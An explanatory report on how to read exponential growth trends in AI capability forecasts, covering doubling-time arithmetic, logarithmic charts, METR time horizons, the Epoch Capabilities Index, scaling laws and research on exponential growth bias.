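# Interpreting Exponential Growth Trends in Forecasts of AI Capability

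## What exponential growth is and how it enters AI forecasts

Exponential growth is growth by a constant proportion in each equal period of time. Savings grow this way at a fixed interest rate, and so does a colony of bacteria while its food lasts. Many forecasters of artificial intelligence claim that some measure of what AI systems can do, or of what companies put into building them, has doubled at a steady pace for years, and they extend that trend into the future.

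People used exponential trends to forecast computing long before the current AI boom, most famously with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling. The best-known chart of an exponential trend in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The Indian Express described researchers and investors studying the chart for signs that the boom was tapering off or speeding up.

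### Three meanings of one word

In everyday English, "exponential" often means fast. Lexicographers record that sense because people use it, although mathematicians write in to complain, according to Merriam-Webster's *Can 'Exponential' Mean 'Lots'?*. Other people use the word to mean accelerating. Brians, in a guide to English usage, includes "rapidly accelerating" in the definition and warns against using the word for growth that is quick but steady. In mathematics, exponential growth is defined as growth by a constant proportion, and only this sense lets forecasters calculate when a trend will reach a given level.

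Fast, accelerating and exponential growth are different things. A warehouse that takes in 10,000 boxes a day fills up fast, but its growth is linear. A falling stone accelerates, but the distance it has fallen doesn't grow by a constant factor each second. It quadruples between the first second and the second, then grows by a factor of 2.25, then 1.8. Savings at 3% interest grow exponentially, but slowly. Cook (2008), in *Exponential growth doesn't mean what you think it means*, also noted that exponential growth can be amazingly fast or painfully slow.

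A series of values measured at equal intervals is exponential if dividing each value by the one before it always gives the same ratio. In the series 5, 10, 20, 40, every ratio is 2. This test needs at least three values, because an exponential curve can be drawn through any two positive numbers. Meyer (2025), in *Exponentially bad phrasing*, therefore called "exponentially higher" meaningless, since it would be true of almost any pair. For the same reason, a new AI model scoring far above the last one is not by itself evidence of exponential progress.

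"Accelerating" can mean two different things in arguments about AI. All exponential growth accelerates in the sense that the absolute gain (the amount added over a period, in the quantity's own units) gets bigger every year, while the proportional rate stays constant. But when AI researchers say that progress is accelerating, they often mean that the doubling time is getting shorter, which is a much stronger claim.

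### Doubling time

The usual way to write exponential growth in AI forecasting is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

Here x₀ is the starting value, t is the time elapsed, and T is the doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every seven months reaches 2 after seven months, 4 after fourteen and 8 after twenty-one. Halfway through the first doubling it is about 1.41 rather than 1.5, because the growth compounds.

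Growth rates often come as a percentage per year. If r is the annual rate as a decimal, then

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 3% a year doubles a quantity in about 23 years, and growth of 30% a year doubles it in about 2.6. There is a popular shortcut, which is to divide 70 by the percentage. It works well at 3% and badly at the rates common in AI. A quantity that grows fivefold in a year has grown by 400%, for which the shortcut gives a doubling time of about two months. The right answer is 5.2 months.

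A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. A doubling time of seven months therefore means growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and four months means a factor of 8. The difference compounds, so after three years the quantity has grown by a factor of about 35 in the first case and 512 in the second.

### Curves that begin alike

Three other kinds of growth compete with the exponential as descriptions of AI progress. Linear growth adds a constant amount per period. Superexponential growth has a doubling time that itself keeps shrinking. And a logistic curve is an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) that looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Its formula is

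x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, m is the date at which the quantity reaches half the ceiling, and k is the proportional growth rate at the very beginning. At any later moment the proportional growth rate is k(1 − x/K). So a logistic curve is slowing down from the start, just not by enough to notice: at a tenth of the ceiling, growth has lost only a tenth of its original rate.

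The table gives made-up numbers for all four. Each quantity starts at 100 and reaches 110 after a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000. In the superexponential column, the first doubling takes about seven years and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Year | Linear | Logistic | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
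| 2 | 120 | 121 | 121 | 121 |
| 5 | 150 | 159 | 161 | 163 |
| 10 | 200 | 244 | 259 | 278 |
| 20 | 300 | 483 | 673 | 931 |
| 30 | 400 | 731 | 1,745 | 4,107 |

After two years the columns are within about 1% of each other. Even the linear one keeps up, because all exponential growth looks linear at first, a point that Lienhard, a broadcaster at the University of Houston, credits to a listener. After five years the logistic and superexponential columns still differ by less than 3%, which is far smaller than the error in most measurements of AI ability. By year 30 they differ by a factor of more than five. (Before year 70 the superexponential formula gives an infinite value, which is a good reason not to take it literally that far out.)

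A close fit to early data therefore does little to show whether growth is exponential or logistic. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not fit a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because with only the left-hand side of an S-curve, tiny changes in the data would shift the estimated ceiling drastically. This is a sound reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

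### Reading a logarithmic scale

Charts of exponential growth usually have a logarithmic scale, an axis on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 100 to 200. Taking logarithms of the growth formula shows what happens to the curve:

log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T

On a chart with a base-2 logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line that rises by one unit per doubling time, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Linear growth becomes less steep over time, logistic growth levels off, and superexponential growth becomes steeper.

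Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists figures from METR's chart that show why people like logarithmic axes. Measured by how long the work takes humans, the software tasks each model could complete grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT) to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On an ordinary axis, o1 would sit about 6% of the way up and the two older models would be barely distinguishable from zero, so the chart would seem to show years of no progress and then a sudden jump. On a logarithmic axis, the models climb in steps of roughly two or three doublings each, making the pattern visible.

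A logarithmic axis makes absolute amounts hard to judge. The increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was three and a half minutes, but it takes up more height on the chart than the nine-hour increase from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6. Forecast errors also look smaller. On an axis running from 30 seconds to 12 hours, a model that managed 8 hours where the trend predicted 12 would be below the line by about 6% of the chart's height, and most people would count the prediction as correct.

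A logarithmic axis also compresses the upper end of uncertainty ranges. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. The interval extends 54 hours above the estimate and 7 hours below it, but on a logarithmic axis the upper part looks only about twice as long as the lower part. Claude Opus 4.6 was above the earlier trend line, but the interval was so wide that Lee could not tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

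### The measures behind AI trends

AI forecasts draw on four main kinds of measure. The most familiar is the benchmark score, which is usually the percentage of a fixed set of test problems that a model gets right. A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, this makes it impossible to draw a long-term trend line.

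A percentage score also can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100%. In *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, the blogger splained criticized a set of charts by the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick. One chart fitted an exponential curve to scores on GDPval, a test that compares AI work with that of human experts, and the curve was due to pass 100% within weeks. Splained concluded that logistic curves fit the data better, which seems right. Splained also concluded that the data are evidence against continuing exponential improvement in AI, but that doesn't follow, because the scores would have to level off even if AI kept improving exponentially.

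METR designed the time horizon partly to avoid this problem. The time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours. AI agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. METR estimates the horizon from each model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at about 197 days over the whole record, and about 131 days counting only models since 2023.

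Even this measure becomes unreliable when models grow too capable for its tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that its task set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that November. They added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding.

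The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale of model capability. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best available score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. This is consistent with METR's exponential trend, because when Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on the other, so the claim that AI is improving exponentially is incomplete unless it names the measure.

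Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all. Calculations are easier to define than capability, and their number has no maximum, unlike a test score that stops at 100%. But a forecaster still has to work out how much each doubling of compute improves capability.

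### From a trend to a forecast

Many of these forecasts try to predict when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. That definition is too vague to put a date on, so each forecaster picks a more definite milestone, and the milestones differ a lot. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer thezvi distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do all digital tasks. Second Thoughts uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. Two people who agree about the trend can therefore give different dates because they are forecasting different milestones.

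Once a forecaster has chosen a measure and a level L that stands for the milestone, the growth formula can be turned around to give the waiting time:

t = T · log₂(L / x₀)

A sixteenfold increase is four doublings, so it takes 16 months at a doubling time of four months and 28 months at seven.

To use that formula, a forecaster has to decide what x should measure and whether it tracks anything people care about outside the test. The forecaster also has to estimate T from past growth, work out how far off that estimate could be, and judge whether the growth will last. The formula takes T as fixed for the whole period, but T would lengthen if growth were logistic and shorten if it were superexponential.

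The forecast date also depends on which level, L, matters. Doubling L delays the date by only one doubling time, but the plausible range for L is much wider than a factor of two. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, and a thousandfold difference in L is ten doublings, which would take a little over three years at the faster pace and nearly six at the slower one.

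## Working out how much a trend adds by a given date

To work out how much a trend adds by a given date, a forecaster needs the starting level and the length of the period as well as the doubling time. The level after time t is x₀ · 2^(t/T). Subtracting the starting level leaves the absolute gain:

gain = x₀ · (2^(t/T) − 1)

The gain is proportional to the starting level x₀, so a trend that starts a tenth as high gains a tenth as much. The period t and the doubling time T affect the gain only through their ratio t/T, the number of doublings in the period. One month of doubling monthly adds x₀, as does ten years of doubling every ten years, because each is one doubling.

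When the period is much shorter than the doubling time, the formula is close to a simpler one:

gain ≈ 0.69 · x₀ · t/T

(0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.) This is why exponential growth looks linear at first. A forecaster who draws a straight line on an ordinary chart will be nearly right over so short a period.

### Three years of doubling every seven months

A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold in three years, because 36 months contain about 5.14 doublings. The factor is the same for any quantity and any starting value.

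How much that growth adds depends heavily on the starting point. If the quantity is the length of task that an AI model can complete, 2 seconds becomes about 71 seconds, while 5 hours becomes about 177 hours. The two trends would be parallel lines on a logarithmic chart, but the first adds about a minute to the task length and the second adds more than four working weeks.

The table applies the formula to other combinations. A doubling time of 35 years corresponds to growth of 2% a year.

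| Doubling time | Period | Growth factor | Gain from 2 seconds | Gain from 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 5 years | 1.10 | 0.2 seconds | 31 minutes |
| 7 months | 1 month | 1.10 | 0.2 seconds | 31 minutes |
| 7 months | 1 year | 3.3 | 4.6 seconds | 11 hours |
| 12 months | 3 years | 8 | 14 seconds | 35 hours |
| 7 months | 3 years | 35 | 69 seconds | 172 hours |
| 4 months | 3 years | 512 | 17 minutes | 2,555 hours |

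The top two rows match because each covers a seventh of a doubling time (five years out of 35 and one month out of seven), which adds about 10%. In the bottom row, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four raises the gain from about a month's work to more than a year's.

Most of the absolute gain also comes late. A quantity that doubles every seven months is at half its final level seven months before the end, so about 88 of the 177 hours in the example are added in the last seven months of the three years. If the trend held for 29 months, about four fifths of the period, and then stopped, the forecast would still be twice the actual level.

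### The time to reach a target

The waiting time for a target level L comes from setting x₀ · 2^(t/T) equal to L, dividing by x₀, taking base-2 logarithms and multiplying by T:

t = T · log₂(L/x₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining, and T is how long each one takes. Going from 5 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year, means growing by a factor of 400, or about 8.6 doublings. At seven months each, that takes about 60 months.

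An error in the doubling time T is added once for every doubling, so with 8.6 doublings to go, each month of error moves the target date by 8.6 months. If the true doubling time is six months, the trend reaches the target in 52 months, and if it is eight months, in 69. For a target only two doublings away, the same uncertainty would move the date by two months in either direction.

An error in the assumed doubling time compounds, so the predicted level is off by a larger factor at later dates. Forecasts that assume doubling times of six and eight months differ by a factor of 1.4 after one year, 2.8 after three years and 8 after six years.

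There is a real example of this in *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a Substack essay that argues for taking the trend seriously. It gives the doubling time of AI task lengths as seven months, then rounds this to doubling twice a year and concludes that task lengths will grow by a factor of a million in a decade. Doubling every six months does give a million. Doubling every seven months gives about 145,000. Rounding away one month made the answer seven times too large. (Either number is enormous, so the essay's general point survives, but a forecaster who wanted a level or a date would care.)

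If the true starting level x₀ is half what the forecaster thought, the predicted level is twice the true level at every date, and the trend reaches any target one doubling time later than predicted, however distant the target is. A better estimate of the current level is therefore more useful for short forecasts, and a better estimate of the doubling time is more useful for long ones. If T is somewhere between six and eight months, a twofold uncertainty in the starting level matters more than the uncertainty in T for the first two years, and less after that.

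### "Exponential" does not mean "soon"

One mistake people make when they skip this arithmetic is to assume that anything growing exponentially is about to change a lot. The gain can be modest if the starting value is small, the growth rate is slow or the period is short. An economy growing at 2% a year will be about 10% larger in five years. If AI models' time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by about 10% a month on average, which is too little to notice in ordinary use.

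The mistake also turns up in arguments about slowdowns. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* claims that progress would still be explosive even if the main trends in AI slowed by a factor of five. For task length alone, that is doubtful. A seven-month doubling time would become 35 months, so after three years a 5-hour task length would reach about 10 hours instead of 177. But the claim covers several trends together, including 25-fold yearly growth in the number of AI models that companies can run, which would still be fast at a fifth of the pace. Whether a slowed trend is still explosive varies from trend to trend, so it has to be calculated for each one.

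### Small now does not mean small later

The other mistake is to see a small number and conclude that it will stay small. This was easy to do early in the COVID-19 pandemic. On March 9, 2020, the United States had 213 confirmed cases in a population of about 330 million. Six days later it had 1,678, so the count was doubling about every two days. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, put the rise over the whole of March at from a few dozen cases to 200,000. That is around twelve doublings in a month. (Confirmed counts also rise when testing expands, so infections themselves may have grown more slowly.)

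*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* retells the philosopher Will MacAskill's comparison between AI and the early spread of COVID-19. In its account, news outlets were reassuring readers that the virus had infected only about 300 people outside China, while people who extended the exponential trend predicted millions of infections. Simple arithmetic supported the second group, since 300 cases that double every three days become about 307,000 after a month. The essay concludes that nobody should be confident that very advanced AI is far off merely because today's AI is not very advanced.

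People disagree about how far the analogy holds. The essay itself concedes that the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI than it was for COVID-19. Epidemiologists knew that the virus was spreading exponentially because each infected person infects others, so new cases are proportional to existing ones while most people are still susceptible. Nobody has identified such a simple mechanism for AI capability. Infections can also be counted directly, whereas AI progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another.

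The pandemic also shows why exponential growth can't be projected indefinitely. If the same growth continued for 75 days, the 300 cases would become ten billion, more than the number of people alive. swyx, in *Constance Crozier*, recalls a chart from the COVID-19 period that showed how hard it is to estimate an S-curve while living through one. swyx complains that people write essays in the early days telling everyone else that they don't understand exponentials, then move on to other subjects when growth levels off.

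The analogy shows that a low current level is no evidence against a high later one, but showing that growth will continue requires evidence about AI itself.

### Exponential growth bias

Psychologists and economists have studied the second mistake, called exponential growth bias, for half a century. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define it as the tendency to linearize exponential functions when judging them intuitively.

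Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975). They showed people an index for five successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Ninety percent of participants estimated less than half the correct value.

Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) modeled these errors in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. In their model, when the true growth factor per step is e^b, people extend the series by multiplying by α · e^(βb) at each step. Here β is the share of the growth rate that they take into account, and α reflects their general willingness to give large numbers. For most participants in the 1975 experiment, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs. With α set to 1, the model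 predicts answers of about 400 for numbers and 180 for graphs, compared with the correct answer of 22,000.

Growth by a factor of 2.7 a year means doubling about every eight months, which is close to the pace METR measured for time horizons. In that respect, the laboratory task resembles reading an AI trend. But the experimenters were testing intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar, for instance, allowed 30 seconds per problem and told participants not to use formal mathematical rules. They also told participants to assume that nothing would stop the trend, whereas someone who gives a low forecast for AI may understand compounding but expect the trend to break.

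Stango and Zinman looked for the bias in household finances, using surveys from the 1970s and 1980s. Interviewers asked people how much they would expect to repay in total on a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. If someone says $1,200, the true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower pays the debt down over the year and owes the full $1,000 only at the start. Someone who overlooks this might answer 20%. The gap between the rate a person states and the true rate measures their bias.

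Households with more exponential-growth bias borrowed more, saved less and favored shorter maturities, even after Stango and Zinman accounted for many other household characteristics. Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, add that these households had lower net worth but did not differ in long-term debt relative to income. These are correlations, so some unmeasured trait could explain both the bias and the borrowing.

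Lammers and colleagues tested the bias on a real trend while it was happening. In late March 2020 they asked Americans online to estimate the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. On average, participants underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7%. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They knew roughly how many cases there were, but their estimates rose in too straight a line.

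### How people read logarithmic charts

Most charts of AI trends have a logarithmic axis, so it matters whether readers understand one. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents a chart of COVID-19 deaths up to April 18, 2020. About half saw it on a linear scale and the rest on a logarithmic one. The researchers then asked whether deaths had increased more between March 31 and April 6 or between April 6 and April 12.

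About 84% of the linear group answered correctly, against about 41% of the logarithmic group. On a similar question about an invented disease, which nobody could answer from the news, the figures were about 92% and 10%. Both logarithmic scores are below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and 10% is low enough to show that the chart misled people. The questions were about absolute gains, but a logarithmic curve flattens whenever proportional growth slows, even if the absolute gains are still getting bigger.

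Romano and colleagues also asked participants to predict total deaths one week later. The total was 39,014 at the time and reached 54,256 a week later. The researchers counted a prediction as accurate if it fell within the 95% range of a standard statistical forecast, roughly 49,000 to 63,000. About 41% of the linear group and about 30% of the logarithmic group made accurate predictions, and the logarithmic group's predictions tended to be higher.

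In other experiments, people made better predictions from logarithmic charts. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, participants anticipated growth better on a logarithmic scale when the growth rate was around 31%, and changing the range of the vertical axis did not affect their predictions. This makes sense if people are good at extending straight lines. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people on scatterplots and found that they extrapolated linear trends precisely and with little bias. By the time of Romano's experiment, US deaths were no longer growing at a steady rate, so the logarithmic chart had no straight line to extend. That may explain part of the disagreement, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

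In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Lithuanian participants read invented case counts for three countries. They described the data better from linear charts but predicted growth better from logarithmic ones. This suggests extending the line on an AI chart's logarithmic axis, then converting the result back into hours with the gain formula, rather than judging the amount by eye.

Misreading a chart doesn't always change which policies people support. Romano and colleagues found that the choice between a logarithmic and a linear scale shifted some policy preferences, but Sevi and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, found no effect on Canadians' support for confinement.

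### What corrects the bias

People estimate exponential growth more accurately when it is stated as a doubling time than as a percentage. The experiment in *Intuition and exponential growth* described the same epidemic to some participants as growing by 26% a day and to others as doubling every three days. The correct answer was about a million cases, but the median guess was 15,000 among people who saw the percentage and 256,000 among those who saw the doubling time. The share who underestimated was 90% with the percentage and 67% with the doubling time. For a slower epidemic, with 9% daily growth or a doubling time of eight days, the shares were 65% and 41%.

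Participants did worst when judging the effect of slowing the epidemic from the faster rate to the slower one. Slowing it would have prevented nearly a million cases, but the median guesses were 8,600 and 82,000. People who underestimate exponential growth evidently also underestimate the effect of changing the growth rate, which is a reason to calculate the effect of an AI slowdown rather than guess it.

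Working through the doublings one at a time also helps. Lammers and colleagues told all participants in one study the current number of US cases and that it was doubling every three days. One group guessed the number 15 days ahead in a single step. The other group first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, and their final estimates were 173% higher. In a separate study, a three-sentence warning about the bias improved people's estimates of past growth.

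Intermediate steps did not help in the older experiments. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants used the same wrong factor whether they went year by year or in one jump. A likely reason for the difference is that Lammers and colleagues supplied the doubling time and matched the steps to it, so participants only had to keep doubling. The earlier participants had to infer the rate from the data, and they inferred it incorrectly.

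More data doesn't fix this either. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, showed 128 psychology students the same growth curve as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw seven numbers gave estimates about a third as high as those of students who saw three, probably because people look at the differences between neighboring points, which shrink as the points get closer together. The students who saw three numbers were more willing to give a large estimate but no more sensitive to the growth rate.

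People estimate exponential growth more accurately when the series is inverted, so that it falls instead of rising. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403. About a quarter of those asked for a future value got it essentially right, and those asked when the series would reach a given level did even better. Prices can be inverted by asking how much gasoline a dollar buys instead of what gasoline costs.

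*Misperception of Exponential Growth* reports that a calculator removes arithmetic mistakes but not conceptual ones. Its participants also strongly overestimated their own accuracy, and people who are sure of their intuition have little reason to check it against the formula.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to people who forecast AI. University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* reports experiments by Nathan Meikle, a business professor, in which people underestimated AI capabilities because of the bias, but this is evidence about people in general. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* attributes repeated underestimates of AI progress to "exponential blindness". But people can also underestimate progress because they have never seen the trend, or because they doubt that it measures anything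 useful. None of the experiments described here separated these explanations, which would require giving AI forecasters a growth rate, asking them to extend it, and checking whether their answers were too low.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose respondents resembled junior AI professionals, and found that their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. This is only mildly reassuring, because the forecasts covered about a year, and even someone who extrapolates linearly can do well over so short a period.

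## Choosing what to measure

Two forecasters can both do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about whether AI is improving exponentially, because they have measured different things. Capability has no unit with a true zero, unlike length, where a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one. People can often agree that one model is better than another, but how much better depends on the scale they choose.

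### The same progress on different scales

If three models released a year apart have time horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours, progress speeds up when measured in hours but is steady when measured in doublings. Both scales rank the models in the same order, but the curve has a different shape on each, and any other order-preserving rescaling, such as taking square roots, would change the shape again.

Whether a series grows by a constant ratio depends on where its scale puts zero. Adding 100 to every value in the series 5, 10, 20, 40 changes the ratios between successive values from a constant 2 to 1.05, 1.09 and 1.17. Checking for a constant ratio is therefore a meaningless test of exponential growth on a scale with an arbitrary zero, such as Celsius or the ECI. For the same reason, GPT-5's ECI score of 150 doesn't make it 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.

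Percentage scores have a similar problem because they can understate progress near a test's ceiling. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, scored 90.2%. Understanding AI puts the practical ceiling at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The score rose only 3.8 points, but the gap to that ceiling shrank from 6.6 points to 2.8, which means GPT-4.1 made fewer than half as many avoidable mistakes as GPT-4.

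Hours give odd results as a measure of capability, even though they look like a more natural unit. METR put the 50% time horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If minutes were amounts of capability, that one version update would have added more than all previous AI research, and the same would be true of every doubling. One possible explanation is that harder tasks take people disproportionately longer. Someone can answer a times-table question in a second but may need days for a graduate-level proof, so a steady rise in the difficulty that models can handle would look exponential in hours.

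Researchers switch between scales for convenience. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI used the ECI unchanged but took the logarithm of the time horizon, which makes both trends roughly linear. This is a reasonable way to compare them, but it doesn't show that capability itself is growing linearly.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Scores on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, but if enough models take both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second test is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used such overlaps to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The ECI uses the same method. Its formula is

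score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With α set to 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%. So a rise from 88% to 95% represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73%.

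A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the 1,324 scores in the data. The search doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force capability to rise in a straight line over time. The capability of the best models still rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

In the paper's units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The two models are 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit is about 24 ECI points. A rate of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024.

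The straight line still depends on the choice of curve. The formula assumes an S-curve of the same basic form for every benchmark, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. Epoch AI's claim that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale follows from the formula, not from an independent check.

The choice of benchmarks matters too. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, on which Claude Mythos appeared to be further ahead of trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that this version contains more coding and agentic tasks (tasks in which a model takes a series of actions by itself). Ho and colleagues note that even arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would give it about twice the weight.

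A single number also hides specialization. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI also refits the whole index when new results arrive, so an old model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Anyone calculating a trend should take all scores from the same version of the index.

### From index points to hours

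Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with capability, which accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). In their fit, the time horizon doubles with each capability gain of about 0.19 units, or 4.5 ECI points. The usual rule of thumb is 5 points per doubling, which Naam states for the 80% horizon in *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

At 14 points a year, the rule implies 14/5 = 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 12/2.8 ≈ 4.3 months. Ho and colleagues give about five months in their text but about four in the footnote that shows the calculation. METR's direct estimate for models since 2023 is 131 days, which is also 4.3 months, though that estimate is for the 50% horizon. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule came from METR's own results.

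The rule is also imprecise. If a doubling takes 4 points, the doubling time is 3.4 months, and if it takes 6, it is 5.1 months. The rule dates from the launch of the index, when time horizons were a few hours at most. Todd used the correlation between METR's results and Anthropic's index to estimate a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for Claude Mythos, but the longest task in METR's test took 30 hours, so there was no way to check the estimate. The rule predicts test results, not performance at work, and Naam finds that the 80% horizons it predicts are 33 times as long as the tasks that AI handles at that success rate inside OpenAI.

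### What more compute buys

The case against exponential progress usually starts from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as developers use more training compute. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. In 2020, a team including Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, found that the loss follows a power law:

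loss = A · (compute)^(−0.05)

Here A is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a fall of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord used the term "scaling paradox" to describe how AI has improved remarkably quickly even though the laws that inspired the spending show extremely poor returns to scale. Others conclude that AI progress is really linear. If capability grows with the logarithm of resources, and resources grow exponentially, then capability rises by a constant amount each year, and by less once growth in spending slows.

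Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources behind it, but that the value of linearly increasing intelligence grows super-exponentially. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay from Notes from the Circus, quotes these remarks and objects that "linearly increasing intelligence" means something only if equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of intelligence, and that nobody has shown they do.

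Ho and colleagues estimated that capability rises by about 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units. On the other scales, that is about 9 ECI points or a fourfold increase in the time horizon. The table compares these gains with the 2020 scaling law.

| Training compute | Loss, relative to start | ECI points gained | Time horizon, relative to start |
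|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00 | 0 | 1× |
| 10× | 0.89 | 9 | 4× |
| 100× | 0.79 | 18 | 17× |
| 1,000× | 0.71 | 28 | 72× |
| 10,000× | 0.63 | 37 | 300× |

Returns to compute look very poor in the loss column but fairly good in the last column, although even there they diminish, since ten times the compute gives only four times the horizon. The figures are illustrative, because they combine fits to different generations of models, and the 0.168 is an average of just three values, ranging from 0.12 to 0.20, for families of Meta's LLaMA models.

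They also leave out better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that these would add around 0.3 units a year even if training compute stayed fixed, more than half of the total trend. The plausible range is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5, but the estimate still weakens the claim that progress depends only on spending.

### Small errors and long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) responds to the scaling paradox by arguing that small gains in accuracy on each step of a task can become large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

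Suppose a task consists of n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

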